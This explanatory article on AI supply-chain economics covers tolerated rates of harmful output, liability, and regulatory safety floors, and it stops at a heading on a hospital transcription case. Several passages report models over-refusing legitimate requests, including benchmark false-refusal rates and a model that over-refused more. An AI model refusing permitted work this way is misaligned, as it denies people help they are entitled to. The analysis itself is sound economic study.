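# Mismatched risk tolerance between AI model developers and the firms that deploy their models

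## What a tolerated rate of harmful output is and why two firms set it differently

Most products that use generative AI have at least two companies behind them. A developer trains a general model and sells access to it, usually for a fee that rises with use. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital, builds a service on that model or uses it in its own work. The user often knows only the deployer's name. Both companies can make the model's outputs safer at their own expense, but they seldom lose the same amount when an output hurts someone. They therefore have reason to disagree about how much harm is too much, even if neither has ever expressed its limit as a number.

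A firm's tolerated rate of harmful output is the highest share of harmful outputs it will accept before paying to reduce that share further. The firm need not state this rate in any policy, but an observer could infer it from the point at which the firm stops spending on safety.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. A customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, and the chatbot gives her legal advice that it is not competent to give. If the advice is wrong and she loses the price of a holiday by following it, she will complain to the agency, which may refund her and will probably lose her business anyway. The developer has already collected its fee for the conversation and may never hear about what happened.

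Besides giving wrong advice, a model can abuse the person it is talking to or reproduce someone's copyrighted work. An agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text, can send a payment to the wrong account or delete records. These failures differ greatly in how much damage they do. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, contrast a request to rewrite a meeting note with a request to carry out an action on a customer's account. The user can fix a bad sentence in the note by hand, but an error on the account may let an unauthorised transaction through. Strictly, then, a firm has a separate tolerated rate for each kind of failure, and Abbas and colleagues attach these rates to the deployment, not the model. For simplicity, the arithmetic below uses one kind of failure with one average loss.

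### Why no firm aims for zero

The basic reasoning comes from the economics of accidents. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would cost 100. Without precautions, it has a 15% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total expected cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is cheapest for everyone combined, because moving to high care would cost 3 more and reduce the expected loss by only 2. This choice still leaves a 10% chance of an accident.

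AI safety work costs money for things such as collecting training data, testing and human review. It also leads to false refusals, in which the model or its filter blocks a legitimate request. In August 2026 the developer Anthropic announced, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a change that reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system hands a query to a less capable model, by about 85%. Requests to interpret lab results or understand symptoms were among those that would now trigger fewer fallbacks.

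The effect of a false refusal depends on how the user reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically sent a flagged prompt to another model, which answered it. Through the programming interface that other companies build on, the same flag produced a refusal unless the company had switched on a fallback. A deployer without a fallback must explain the refusal to its customers.

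The evidence is mixed on how tight the trade-off is between harm and false refusals. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models whose weights are public. On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless ones and produced unsafe content for 0.30% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 29.71% of the toxic ones. Those two results fit a trade-off, but Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and the two error rates had almost no correlation across all 21 models (−0.032). The models were mostly small, and the harmful-compliance figures shifted a good deal with the choice of AI judge.

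Most likely, a developer using a given set of techniques faces a real trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and better techniques ease it. Anthropic's releases are consistent with this. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 responded harmlessly to harmful requests at high rates and had some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

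### A formula for the tolerated rate

A simple model puts these costs together. Let r be the rate of harmful output, N the number of outputs a year, and L the average loss from a harmful one. Let s be the share of loss borne, the part of the damage that a given firm ends up paying for in money or lost business. Finally, let k measure how hard it is to reduce r. The firm chooses r to minimise

N·s·L·r + k/r

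The first term is the harm that the firm expects to pay for. The second is the cost of safety, and it doubles each time the rate halves. That shape is an assumption, though a reasonable one: Tsoy's model has accidents fall as a power of the amount of safety-training data, with data costs rising in proportion, and when the power is one the result is k/r. Setting the derivative N·s·L − k/r² to zero gives the best rate:

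r = √(k/(N·s·L))

At that rate the two terms are equal, so a firm that follows the formula spends as much on safety as it expects to lose from harmful output.

Some invented figures show how it behaves. Take N = 1 million outputs a year, L = $10,000 and k = $90. A deployer that bears 90% of the loss picks a rate of 1 in 10,000. It expects 100 harmful outputs, pays $900,000 for its part of the damage and spends another $900,000 on safety. A developer that bears the other 10%, looking at the same million outputs, picks 3 in 10,000 and spends $300,000. The square root softens the difference, so that a ninefold gap in exposure becomes a threefold gap in rates. (Were safety harder to buy, with accidents falling only as the square root of the data, the gap would be about twofold.)

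With one customer, the developer tolerates a higher rate than the deployer, but developers usually have more than one. In Tsoy's set-up, the provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, while a downstream firm's training benefits only that firm. If one fix by the developer serves 1,000 deployers like this one, N rises to 1 billion, k stays at $90, and the developer's tolerated rate falls to about 9.5 in a million.

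| Who chooses | Outputs the fix covers | Share of loss borne | Tolerated rate (per million outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 1 million | 90% | 100 |
| Developer with one deployer | 1 million | 10% | 300 |
| Developer with 1,000 deployers | 1 billion | 10% | 9.5 |

With these figures, the order reverses once the developer has more than nine such customers, and the developer becomes stricter than any of them. It is still laxer than would be best overall, because a single party that bore the whole loss across all 1,000 deployments would choose a rate of 3 in a million.

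False refusals weaken this reversal because an engineer can build a filter once, but the number of requests it wrongly blocks grows in proportion to traffic. Suppose that half of the $90 is one-off engineering and half is false refusals at a volume of 1 million. At 1 billion outputs, the engineering half is still $45, but false refusals cost $45,000. The developer's best rate rises to about 212 in a million, so it again tolerates a higher rate than the deployer. With this split of the losses, the reversal holds only if false refusals make up less than about a ninth of the cost of safety at the single deployer's scale.

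That calculation assumes the developer bears the full cost of every blocked request. If most of that cost falls on deployers, whose customers are turned away, the developer will discount false refusals much as it discounts harm. If it counted only a tenth of their cost, its tolerated rate would fall to about 67 in a million, below the deployer's 100. The formula alone therefore does not determine which firm is stricter.

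### What else pulls the two rates apart

The share of a loss that each firm bears depends partly on law and partly on negotiation. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between the company supplying a model and the company modifying it can affect which of them carries the risk of liability. In *AI Deliverables and Liability*, the law firm Morgan Lewis describes the opposing views that vendors and customers bring to that negotiation. Customers hold that a vendor should be responsible for its work whatever tools it used. Vendors reply that the customer's own inputs shape the output, and that open-ended liability is hard to justify given the fees they charge.

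Both shares can also be small. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models deployers who bear a fraction of the social cost of AI failures and finds that they check too little whenever that fraction is below one. When enforcement is lax, or the harm is diffuse and slow to appear, the fraction approaches zero and so does the amount of checking.

Reputation can make a developer's exposure much larger than its legal share, because an incident at one deployer can lose it business with others. If the travel agency's chatbot makes the news, the agency's rivals and the developer's customers in unrelated industries may consider dropping the model too. In the worked example, the developer bears $1,000 of each harmful output and the deployer $9,000. If each incident also cost the developer $8,000 in lost business elsewhere, the gap would close even before counting any pooling of the fix. How often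 this happens is uncertain. Tsoy assumes that the provider suffers no direct reputational loss, because outsiders find it hard to blame a company that does not control how its customers further train and deploy the model. That assumption seems right for a wrong answer about a cancelled holiday, but less so for a scandal in which every headline includes the model's name.

Rare but catastrophic misuse also affects the two firms differently. A travel agency has little reason to think about cyberattacks, and it loses a sale whenever a filter wrongly blocks a customer. A developer that serves the whole public must expect some attackers among its users. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its Fable 5.1 model because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, and it accepted that its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, would still block some benign uses. Abbas and colleagues would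 leave the gravest harms out of any cost calculation. Where nobody can justify a monetary value for a harm, they set a ceiling on its probability that may not be exceeded for any saving. A firm that reasons this way no longer minimises the formula for those harms, and uses the ceiling as its tolerated rate.

Some of a developer's worries have no counterpart on the deployer's side. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that it limits the model's help with building frontier language models because such help could speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. A deployer that wants this help is refused it but has no stake in Anthropic's reason for refusing.

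Deployers are often stricter than developers because of the stakes in their own settings. Abbas and colleagues set out failure budgets for five settings in which firms might use the same technology. The budget is moderate for a research assistant, since its users can often check the answer. It is very low for irreversible actions in high-volume customer support, and extremely low for severe clinical errors in an offline hospital assistant. A developer selling to all of these can hardly choose a default that suits each, because the hospital will find it too loose and the research team may find it too strict. Expertise also matters, through k. Tsoy assumes that a deployer's own data do more for safety on its own tasks than the provider's general data, which makes a given reduction in harm easier for the deployer to achieve.

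Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because a court can take only what he has. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm regardless of fault, a party with few enough assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with wealth. A start-up with $100,000 in assets that could cause a $1 million loss will therefore use $100,000 as L in the formula. Its tolerated rate will be a little over three times that of an otherwise identical firm that could pay in full.

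Insurance does not easily fix this. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never otherwise have borne, so he may sensibly buy none. The obvious remedies are to require minimum assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both can undesirably exclude poorer parties from an activity, and that compulsory insurance strengthens the incentive to take care only when insurers can observe how careful the policyholder is. The poorer party can be the developer rather than the deployer, as when a hospital group buys a model from a small specialist company.

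### When both firms can take care

Making one firm bear the whole loss would not necessarily lead to the right rate or make the disagreement irrelevant, because each firm can usually take some precautions better than the other. The developer can retrain the model, while the travel agency can keep the chatbot away from legal questions or have a clerk read its answers.

*Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) was among the first formal studies of how liability rules affect such parties. In Shavell's version, an injurer and a victim can each take care, and an accident would again cost 100.

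| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Victim only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Injurer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

The best outcome requires both parties to take care, but a party that bears none of the loss has no reason to. If the injurer must pay for the full loss, the injurer takes care, but the victim, certain of full compensation, gains nothing by spending 2 on care, so the total cost remains at 13. With no liability, the victim takes care and the injurer does not, and the total cost is 14.

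A party that bears some of the loss may still have too little reason to take care. Suppose a contract splits every loss in Shavell's example 90 to 10, with the larger share on the injurer. The other party could still lower the expected loss from 10 to 6, but it would keep only 0.4 of that saving of 4, and its care costs 2, so it will not take care. With these figures, an even split is the only fixed division that lets both parties recover the cost of their care, and neither gains anything beyond that.

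Liability rules that depend on conduct do better. Under negligence, an injurer who meets a standard of due care owes nothing. In the example, the injurer finds it worth spending 3 to meet that standard, because doing so avoids an expected liability of 12. The victim then bears all of the remaining loss, and therefore spends 2 to lower it from 10 to 6. Each party faces the full consequence of its own carelessness, although the loss is paid only once. The drawback, as Shavell observes, is that to set the right standard for one party, a court must generally work out the right level of care for the other as well, since each depends on the other's costs. A court would find this hard to do for a language model and the product around it.

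When this argument is applied to AI, the deployer is often not the victim. The person hurt may be a customer or a stranger, so the relevant case is one in which two parties together injure a third. Golding examines that case in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, citing Landes and Posner's 1980 analysis of it. A party that isn't exposed to the loss still has no motive to prevent it, but neither firm is now motivated by the prospect of being injured itself.

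The other qualification is that a liability rule may not correct the volume of activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes how carefully a party acts from how much it acts. A driver who meets the standard of care has no reason to drive fewer miles, though every mile adds risk. For both parties to choose the right amount of activity, each would have to bear all the losses, and no liability rule can charge the same loss in full to two people. In the formula's terms, a rule may bring r to the right level for both firms and still leave N too high for one of them. Shavell notes that a tax on activity could correct this.

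### Whether the two firms could bargain the difference away

The law's allocation of liability may matter less than all this implies. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to his herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third costs him the $3 he turns down. Either way, he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him beyond his other costs, so the rule changes who pays but not the size of the herd.

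The same logic can apply between a developer and a deployer. If the invented example has a single deployer and only the developer can make the fix, the developer left alone settles at 300 harmful outputs in a million. The rate that minimises the two firms' combined costs is about 95. Moving to that rate would leave the developer about $440,000 a year worse off and save the deployer about $1.85 million. Any payment between those sums leaves both better off, and two sensible firms should agree on one. Tsoy's travel agencies can pay the provider to do more safety training, or they can train a safer model on their private data.

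In Medema's (2020) modern statement, the Coase theorem applies only if the parties are rational and transactions cost nothing. Coase called the second assumption "very unrealistic". Someone has to find the other party, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If these steps cost more than the bargain would gain, the original legal position stands. A developer with thousands of small customers will not negotiate a rate of harmful output with each. If a fix protects all of them, each customer also has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it.

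Inspection is probably the harder problem. Shavell (1980) describes diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell one kitchen from another. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so it doesn't spend the extra money. When customers know each seller's risk, sellers take the same care whatever the liability rule. A deployer choosing a model is somewhere between these cases. It can read published test results, but those may be a poor guide to how often the model will go wrong on questions about cancelled holidays.

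One way to avoid the cost of bargaining is for a single company to both develop and deploy the model. Coase argued that firms exist partly to replace such bargains with administrative decisions, and a developer that runs its own chatbot has no separate deployer to disagree with. Another way is for a regulator to set a minimum level of safety, though models of the AI supply chain differ on whether a low minimum could backfire.

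Even if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would consider only their own losses. Coase's farmer owned the crops at stake, but the person who follows an AI's wrong advice is usually absent from the negotiation, and neither firm counts the part of her loss that she cannot recover. If the developer and the deployer together bore only half of the damage in the worked example, they would agree on a rate of about 134 in a million instead of 95.

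## Two economic models of safety spending by developers and deployers

When a developer and a deployer fail to agree on a safer product, a regulator can impose a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that one or both must reach. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that a low floor on the deployer alone can make the product less safe than no floor. Tsoy models a similar supply chain and finds no such effect. Much of the difference comes from how the deployer pays the developer in each model.

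### A game with shared revenue

Laufer and colleagues call the developer a generalist, hence the G in the formulas below, and the deployer a domain specialist. The regulator moves first by announcing any floors. The two firms then agree on the developer's share of revenue, δ, which leaves 1 − δ for the deployer. Next the developer builds a model with safety level β0, and finally the deployer adapts it and brings safety up to β1. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. In the simplest version safety is the product's only attribute, and the payoffs are

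U_G = δ·r·β1 − c0·β0²

U_D = (1−δ)·r·β1 − c1·(β1−β0)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, not the rate of harmful output as it was earlier. The constants c0 and c1 set each firm's cost of safety work, and the squared terms make each additional unit cost more than the last. Safety is an abstract score, and a firm that contributes less of it in effect tolerates a higher rate of harmful output. Both firms care about the score only because customers pay for it.

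The way to solve such a game is to start from the last move. One more unit of safety brings the deployer (1−δ)·r and costs it 2·c1·(β1−β0) at the margin, so it stops after adding (1−δ)·r/(2·c1). That amount does not depend on β0, which means that the deployer adds the same increment to a safe model as to an unsafe one. The developer can therefore count on each unit of its own work to raise final safety by a full unit. It earns δ·r from that unit and stops at β0 = δ·r/(2·c0). Without any rules, final safety is the sum of the two contributions:

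β1 = δ·r/(2·c0) + (1−δ)·r/(2·c1)

Suppose the firms split revenue evenly (δ = 0.5) whatever the regulator does, with r = 4 and c0 = c1 = 1. Each firm contributes 1 unit, so final safety is 2. Revenue is 8, so each firm takes 4, spends 1 and keeps 3.

A single company that did both jobs would contribute 2 units at each stage, reach a safety level of 4 and earn 8 in total instead of 6. The separate firms contribute less because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue from it.

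### A floor on the deployer alone

If the regulator now requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 1.6, safety falls from 2 to 1.6, because the developer can profitably stop contributing. Without the rule, if the developer contributed nothing, the deployer would add only 1 unit and the developer's revenue would fall to 2. With the rule, the deployer must add 1.6 units. This costs it 2.56 out of revenue of 3.2, and the remaining 0.64 is still better than walking away. The developer also collects 3.2 and spends nothing, so it is better off than before, when it made a profit of 3.

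The firms began with equal contributions. The floor moved the developer's contribution to 0 and the deployer's to 1.6, which made the developer the party that tolerates more harm.

The developer saves 1 by stopping work and loses 2 for each unit by which final safety drops, so it will accept a drop of up to half a unit. Floors between 1.5 and 2 therefore backfire, while floors below 1.5 change nothing. A regulator that cautiously sets a floor slightly below current practice would thus reduce safety.

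Laufer and colleagues prove that in their game, with quadratic costs and any revenue share strictly between 0 and 1, some floor on the deployer below the unregulated level of safety reduces safety. A given floor does this if and only if it is below the unregulated level and the developer earns more by doing the bare minimum that keeps the deployer in business than it earned without the rule. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share grows. With the other figures unchanged, a developer that takes 20% of revenue cuts back only for floors between 1.8 and 2, while one that takes 80% cuts back for floors from about 1.22 upward.

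In the full game, the firms settle the revenue share after the floor is announced, so the deployer can ask for a larger share, but a floor can still backfire. The theorem covers every division of the revenue except giving it all to one firm, and simulations with several standard bargaining rules also produced backfiring. Laufer and colleagues then let the firms invest in performance as well as safety and solved 49,686 such games by computer. Backfiring appeared again, under floors that were set just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the deployer. In a separate example with one developer and three deployers, a floor on the deployers lowered safety in two of the three products.

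### Floors on both firms

Suppose instead that the regulator requires 1.2 units of safety from the developer's model and 2.4 from the finished product. Each firm now contributes 1.2 units at a cost of 1.44 and receives 4.8, which leaves it with 3.36. Safety and both firms' payoffs are higher than they would be without rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
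|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Deployer must reach 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Developer 1.2, deployer 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The firms need a law to secure this profitable outcome because the deployer would break an agreement that wasn't enforced. If they agreed to 1.2 and 2.4 without a law, the developer would have to go first. Once the developer had put in its 1.2 units, the deployer would earn 3.4 by adding 1 unit and only 3.36 by keeping its word. It would therefore add 1, leaving the developer with 2.96, less than it earns with no deal. The developer would foresee this and not start. The floors work as a commitment device, and the two firms together would pay up to 0.72 to have them.

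Laufer and colleagues show that such a pair of floors exists for any revenue share strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the regulator sets the developer's floor ε above its unregulated level and the deployer's 2ε above its own. The developer then gains δ·r·ε − c0·ε² and the deployer gains (1−δ)·r·ε − c1·ε², and both amounts are positive if ε is small enough. In the example, both gains peak at ε = 1, where the floors are 2 and 4 and the firms do exactly what a single company would. The gains fall to zero at ε = 2, and stricter floors leave both firms worse off than no rule.

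The table also shows why a floor of 2.4 on the deployer alone is a poor substitute for floors on both firms. Final safety is the same, but the developer contributes almost none of it and the deployer earns nothing, so a real deployer would probably drop the product. A modest floor on the developer is enough to prevent the earlier damage. If the deployer's floor is 1.6, a developer floor of 0.5 makes cutting back unprofitable, and safety returns to 2.

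Laufer and colleagues suggest that the commitment effect may explain why some AI firms openly ask for regulation. A firm may also welcome a rule because it burdens smaller rivals, but a game with only one developer cannot include that motive. An enforceable contract could have the same effect as the floors if the two firms could measure safety well enough to specify the levels in it. The regulator has the same measurement problem, and to choose useful floors it would also need to know roughly what each firm would do without them.

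### Bargained fees and competing deployers

Tsoy's supply chain has one developer and several deployers that compete for the same customers, like the travel agencies described earlier. The developer first decides how much safety data to collect, n. It then bargains with each deployer separately over an access fee. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add, k, and finally chooses how much to sell. (In this model k is a quantity of data and not the difficulty of reducing harm.)

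The cost of accidents falls as a power, p, of a deployer's effective data, k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's general data carry over to the deployer's task. If ρ is 0.5, then 2,500 of the developer's examples are worth 50 of the deployer's own. Let b be the size of the accident cost per sale, A the amount by which a deployer's profit falls when its cost per sale rises by 1, and λ the price of one data point. The deployer minimises

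A·b/(k + n^ρ)^p + λ·k

and the solution is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (p·A·b/λ)^(1/(1+p))

Each deployer has a target, k_m, and buys enough data to make up the difference between that target and what the developer has already supplied. With p = 1 the target is √(A·b/λ), which has the same square-root form as the tolerated-rate formula. If the target is 100 and the developer supplies the equivalent of 50, the deployer adds 50. If the developer supplies 80, the deployer adds 20, and the product is exactly as safe as before. The developer's extra work makes the product safer only once it supplies more than 100.

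In this economic model, the developer suffers no direct loss from accidents, so it invests in safety only to earn a higher fee. A safer AI model saves each deployer money, and bargaining gives the developer a fraction of that saving. The developer collects this fraction from every customer but pays for the safety data only once, so its return grows with the number of customers. With enough customers, the developer exceeds the deployers' target, and they stop buying safety data. This matches the reversal in the earlier arithmetic, where a developer with many customers became stricter than any one of them.

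The same fraction leads to underinvestment. If 40 deployers each pay 4 per data point, the developer pays 1, ρ = 0.5 and the savings are split evenly, the developer will collect 1,600 points. These are worth 40 of its own points to each deployer, which will then add 60 more. Total spending across the industry would be lowest if the developer collected 6,400 points, worth 80 to each deployer, and each deployer added 20. Spending would then fall from 11,200 to 9,600. The deployers would be willing to pay for this as a group, but each negotiates alone, and only after the developer has chosen how much to collect. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

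In this example the underinvestment wastes money without making anyone less safe, because every product reaches 100 under either plan. It starts to cost safety once the developer has enough customers to do all the work itself. If the target stayed at 100, that would happen at 100 customers. (In the full model the target falls somewhat as more deployers compete, since thinner profits leave each of them with less to protect.)

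The way the developer charges also affects how much it spends on safety. A per-token fee, which rises with the amount of text the model processes, makes each sale more expensive for the deployer, so the deployer sells less and loses ground to rivals. A subscription, which in this model is a fixed sum on top of the bare cost of running the system, has no such effect. With ten deployers offering moderately similar services, each dollar that reaches the developer through per-token fees costs a deployer about $1.23. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the developer then gets about 41 cents of each dollar the deployer gains, compared with 50 cents under a subscription. A developer that charges a subscription therefore gains more from safety work and does more of it. The extra work benefits the public only if the developer is already past the deployers' target, because below that level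 the deployers respond by doing less themselves.

The market mostly uses the weaker arrangement, at least for API access. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a business market that meters use by the token. It preliminarily estimates that a 1% rise in price reduces use by slightly more than 1%, which supports the idea that per-token fees discourage sales.

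Competition among deployers pushes in the other direction. A travel agency with a safer chatbot wins customers from other agencies, which is a gain for that agency but not for the industry as a whole. With the same ten deployers and p = 1, each aims for about twice as much effective data as would maximise the industry's combined profit. That profit doesn't account for the harm accidents do to people, so the result doesn't mean that deployers aim for too much safety.

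### Whether the timing of the bargain explains the difference

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement for deployers changes nothing if it is at or below their own target. A higher one makes them buy more data, and the developer never responds by collecting less. Neither this kind of requirement nor one for the developer ever reduces total safety, but a moderate requirement for the developer may not increase it. In the 40-deployer example, requiring 6,400 data points from the developer would only shift work from the deployers to the developer and save money. Very strict requirements can drive firms out of the market.

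Tsoy attributes the contrast to the earlier paper's quadratic costs, lack of competition between deployers and less direct treatment of bargaining. The order of events is a likely reason that bargaining matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix the revenue share before anyone invests, so a developer that invests less keeps the same percentage. In Tsoy's model, the firms settle the fee after the developer has invested, so a deployer can offer less for a model that leaves it with more work.

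The numerical example can test this if the firms still share revenue but negotiate the share after the developer has made its contribution, with equal bargaining power. Under the usual assumption, Nash bargaining, they choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains. Without rules, the developer now contributes about 0.86 and final safety is about 2.20. A floor of 2 on the deployer still backfires with this later negotiation. The developer cuts its contribution to 0.67 and earns 2.67 instead of 2.15, while safety falls to 2.

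Changing the form of payment does remove it. Suppose that, after the developer has invested, the deployer pays a flat fee equal to half of what remains after its safety costs. Because the deployer keeps all the revenue from any further safety work, it now adds 2 units. The developer contributes 1 and earns 3, and final safety is 3. If the developer instead contributed nothing under a floor of 2.4, the deployer would have to spend 5.76 out of revenue of 9.6. The developer would get half of the remaining 3.84, or 1.92, which is less than the 3 it earns by contributing. No floor below 3 makes it worthwhile for the developer to cut back.

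A revenue share gives the deployer too little incentive to invest in safety. A safety floor then forces it to spend more than its own share justifies, and the developer receives part of the extra revenue without paying any of the cost. Under a flat fee based on what the deployer has left, the developer bears part of that cost. The flat-fee version still has quadratic costs and a single deployer, so neither feature can be the cause of backfiring.

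Topping up by deployers is a further safeguard in Tsoy's model. If deployers agreed on fees before the developer invested, the developer's income would already be settled and it would have almost no reason to collect safety data. The deployers would still buy enough to reach their target, because the target does not depend on the fee. Safety could be lower than when fees are agreed after the investment, but a floor below the target would not reduce it further. Timing therefore explains why the developer invests at all in this model, but not why a floor doesn't backfire.

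Neither form of payment fits a small deployer that buys access at list price. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) comes closer, because it models a developer that sets its own prices for two competing firms, although it is about product quality. At list prices, the developer's fee does not fall when one deployer has to do more safety work. A developer that neglected safety would lose money only if customers used the model less or left for a rival. A minimum safety requirement for deployers could therefore weaken the developer's incentive to invest in safety, much as in the revenue-sharing game, unless deployers voluntarily add to the developer's safety work or are quick to leave.

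### What both models leave out

Neither basic model makes the developer liable for accidents, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the standard warning that a party not exposed to liability tends to invest too little in safety. Fees partly address this problem in Tsoy's model, but they pass on to the developer only the losses that deployers themselves bear.

An extension of that model shifts some of the existing liability from deployers to the developer. Safety spending and profits stay the same, and the developer recovers its new costs through higher fees. This is essentially Coase's result, and it depends on favorable conditions, since the firms bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the price. The effect of adding new liability is less certain, because it increases the reward for preventing accidents but also makes the technology less profitable,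 which leaves less to invest. The first effect is larger when safety data can prevent most of these accidents.

The models also leave out catastrophic harm. Tsoy considers only smaller errors that become rarer as training data grow. Laufer and colleagues combine every kind of risk into one score, so a very rare disaster counts only through its effect on revenue. When an appendix to Tsoy's paper includes accident victims' losses in social welfare, the best level of safety spending does not always rise. Safer products sell more, and if many accidents are unpreventable, the extra sales bring extra accidents. Shavell's point about activity levels also applies here.

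Both papers assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the floors perfectly. They also assume that a deployer can only add to the safety of the model it buys, so neither covers a deployer that loosens the developer's filters. Both begin with a single developer. Tsoy argues that rival developers would lower fees without changing safety spending if customers find it hard to switch. If switching were free, developers would compete until none of them earned anything from its customers.

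### Whether business buyers pay for safety

The revenue-sharing game depends on customers paying more for a safer product, and the bargaining model depends on deployers paying more for a safer model. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much extra a business will pay for a lower rate of harmful output, or how many businesses switch suppliers to get one. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from surveys.

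Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American business decision makers in July. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees that had changed their AI arrangements in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and 22% gave lower cost. But a travel agency worried about leaks of its booking records would choose the first answer even if it hadn't considered its chatbot's legal advice. Accuracy is more relevant because wrong advice is one kind of harmful output, and 78% of decision makers at these companies called accuracy very important. However, managers can call a quality important in a survey without spending anything on it.

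In an older Menlo Ventures survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, organisations moving to a new model cited "security and safety considerations" slightly more often than price (46% against 44%). Again, the wording does not separate concerns about harmful output from concerns about data protection.

Other surveys give more weight to what models can do. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveys 100 executives at large companies and traces Anthropic's gains mainly to improved capabilities. Wang, Kahl and Xu disclose that their investment firm owns a stake in OpenAI. G2's *Proof Before Premium* found that 66% of 558 buyers would accept only a modest and justified premium for AI. G2 reports that efficiency was the main reason for paying more, at 84%.

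People who argue that safety sells most often cite Anthropic's growth. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* credits the predictability of Anthropic's models for the company's 40% share of business spending on language models. The same article gives Anthropic 54% of the coding market, so its models' programming skill could explain much of the lead. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) uses payment records, which are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March 2026, even though the US Defense Department had just designated the company a security risk. The designation evidently did not deter buyers, but payment records cannot show what attracted them.

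Buyers seem to value something beyond test scores. Demirer and colleagues found that models with public weights cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet accounted for under 30% of the tokens that customers used. Customers who chose closed models may have been paying partly for safety, but reliability, technical support or habit could also explain their choice, and the data do not separate these explanations.

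Sellers seem to doubt that safety brings in much money. Lee (2026), in *AI Vendor Race*, reports that chief executives of technology companies rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee argues that they are wrong, because better safeguards would help them close sales faster.

Switching between developers looks limited. Demirer and colleagues found that even among firms using several models, most gave more than 90% of their use to one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* finds that a new model rarely draws its demand from customers of rival developers. However, 81% of the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed were using or testing at least three families of models, and such companies could switch fairly easily after a serious incident. For a small deployer that has built its product around one model and pays list prices, the threat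 to leave over a slightly higher rate of harmful output is probably weak, so the developer has little to fear from doing less to prevent such output.

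## A speech-to-text model in hospitals

In both economic models the deployer pays the developer, which gives the developer some reason to care about harm. But when OpenAI released its speech-to-text model, Whisper, in September 2022, anyone could download and run it for free. Software companies were soon using it to draft medical notes.

In its announcement, OpenAI offered Whisper as "a foundation for building useful applications". It put the warnings in the model card, a document describing a model's intended uses and known faults, which appears on Whisper's Hugging Face page. There OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges deployers to test it in their own setting first. OpenAI also acknowledges that Whisper sometimes writes words nobody spoke, perhaps because it predicts the likely next word while transcribing, and that the company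 cannot hold people to the intended uses after release. The Decoder reported the warning about unspoken words in 2022, so deployers could have known of the fault from the start.

### How Nabla came to use it

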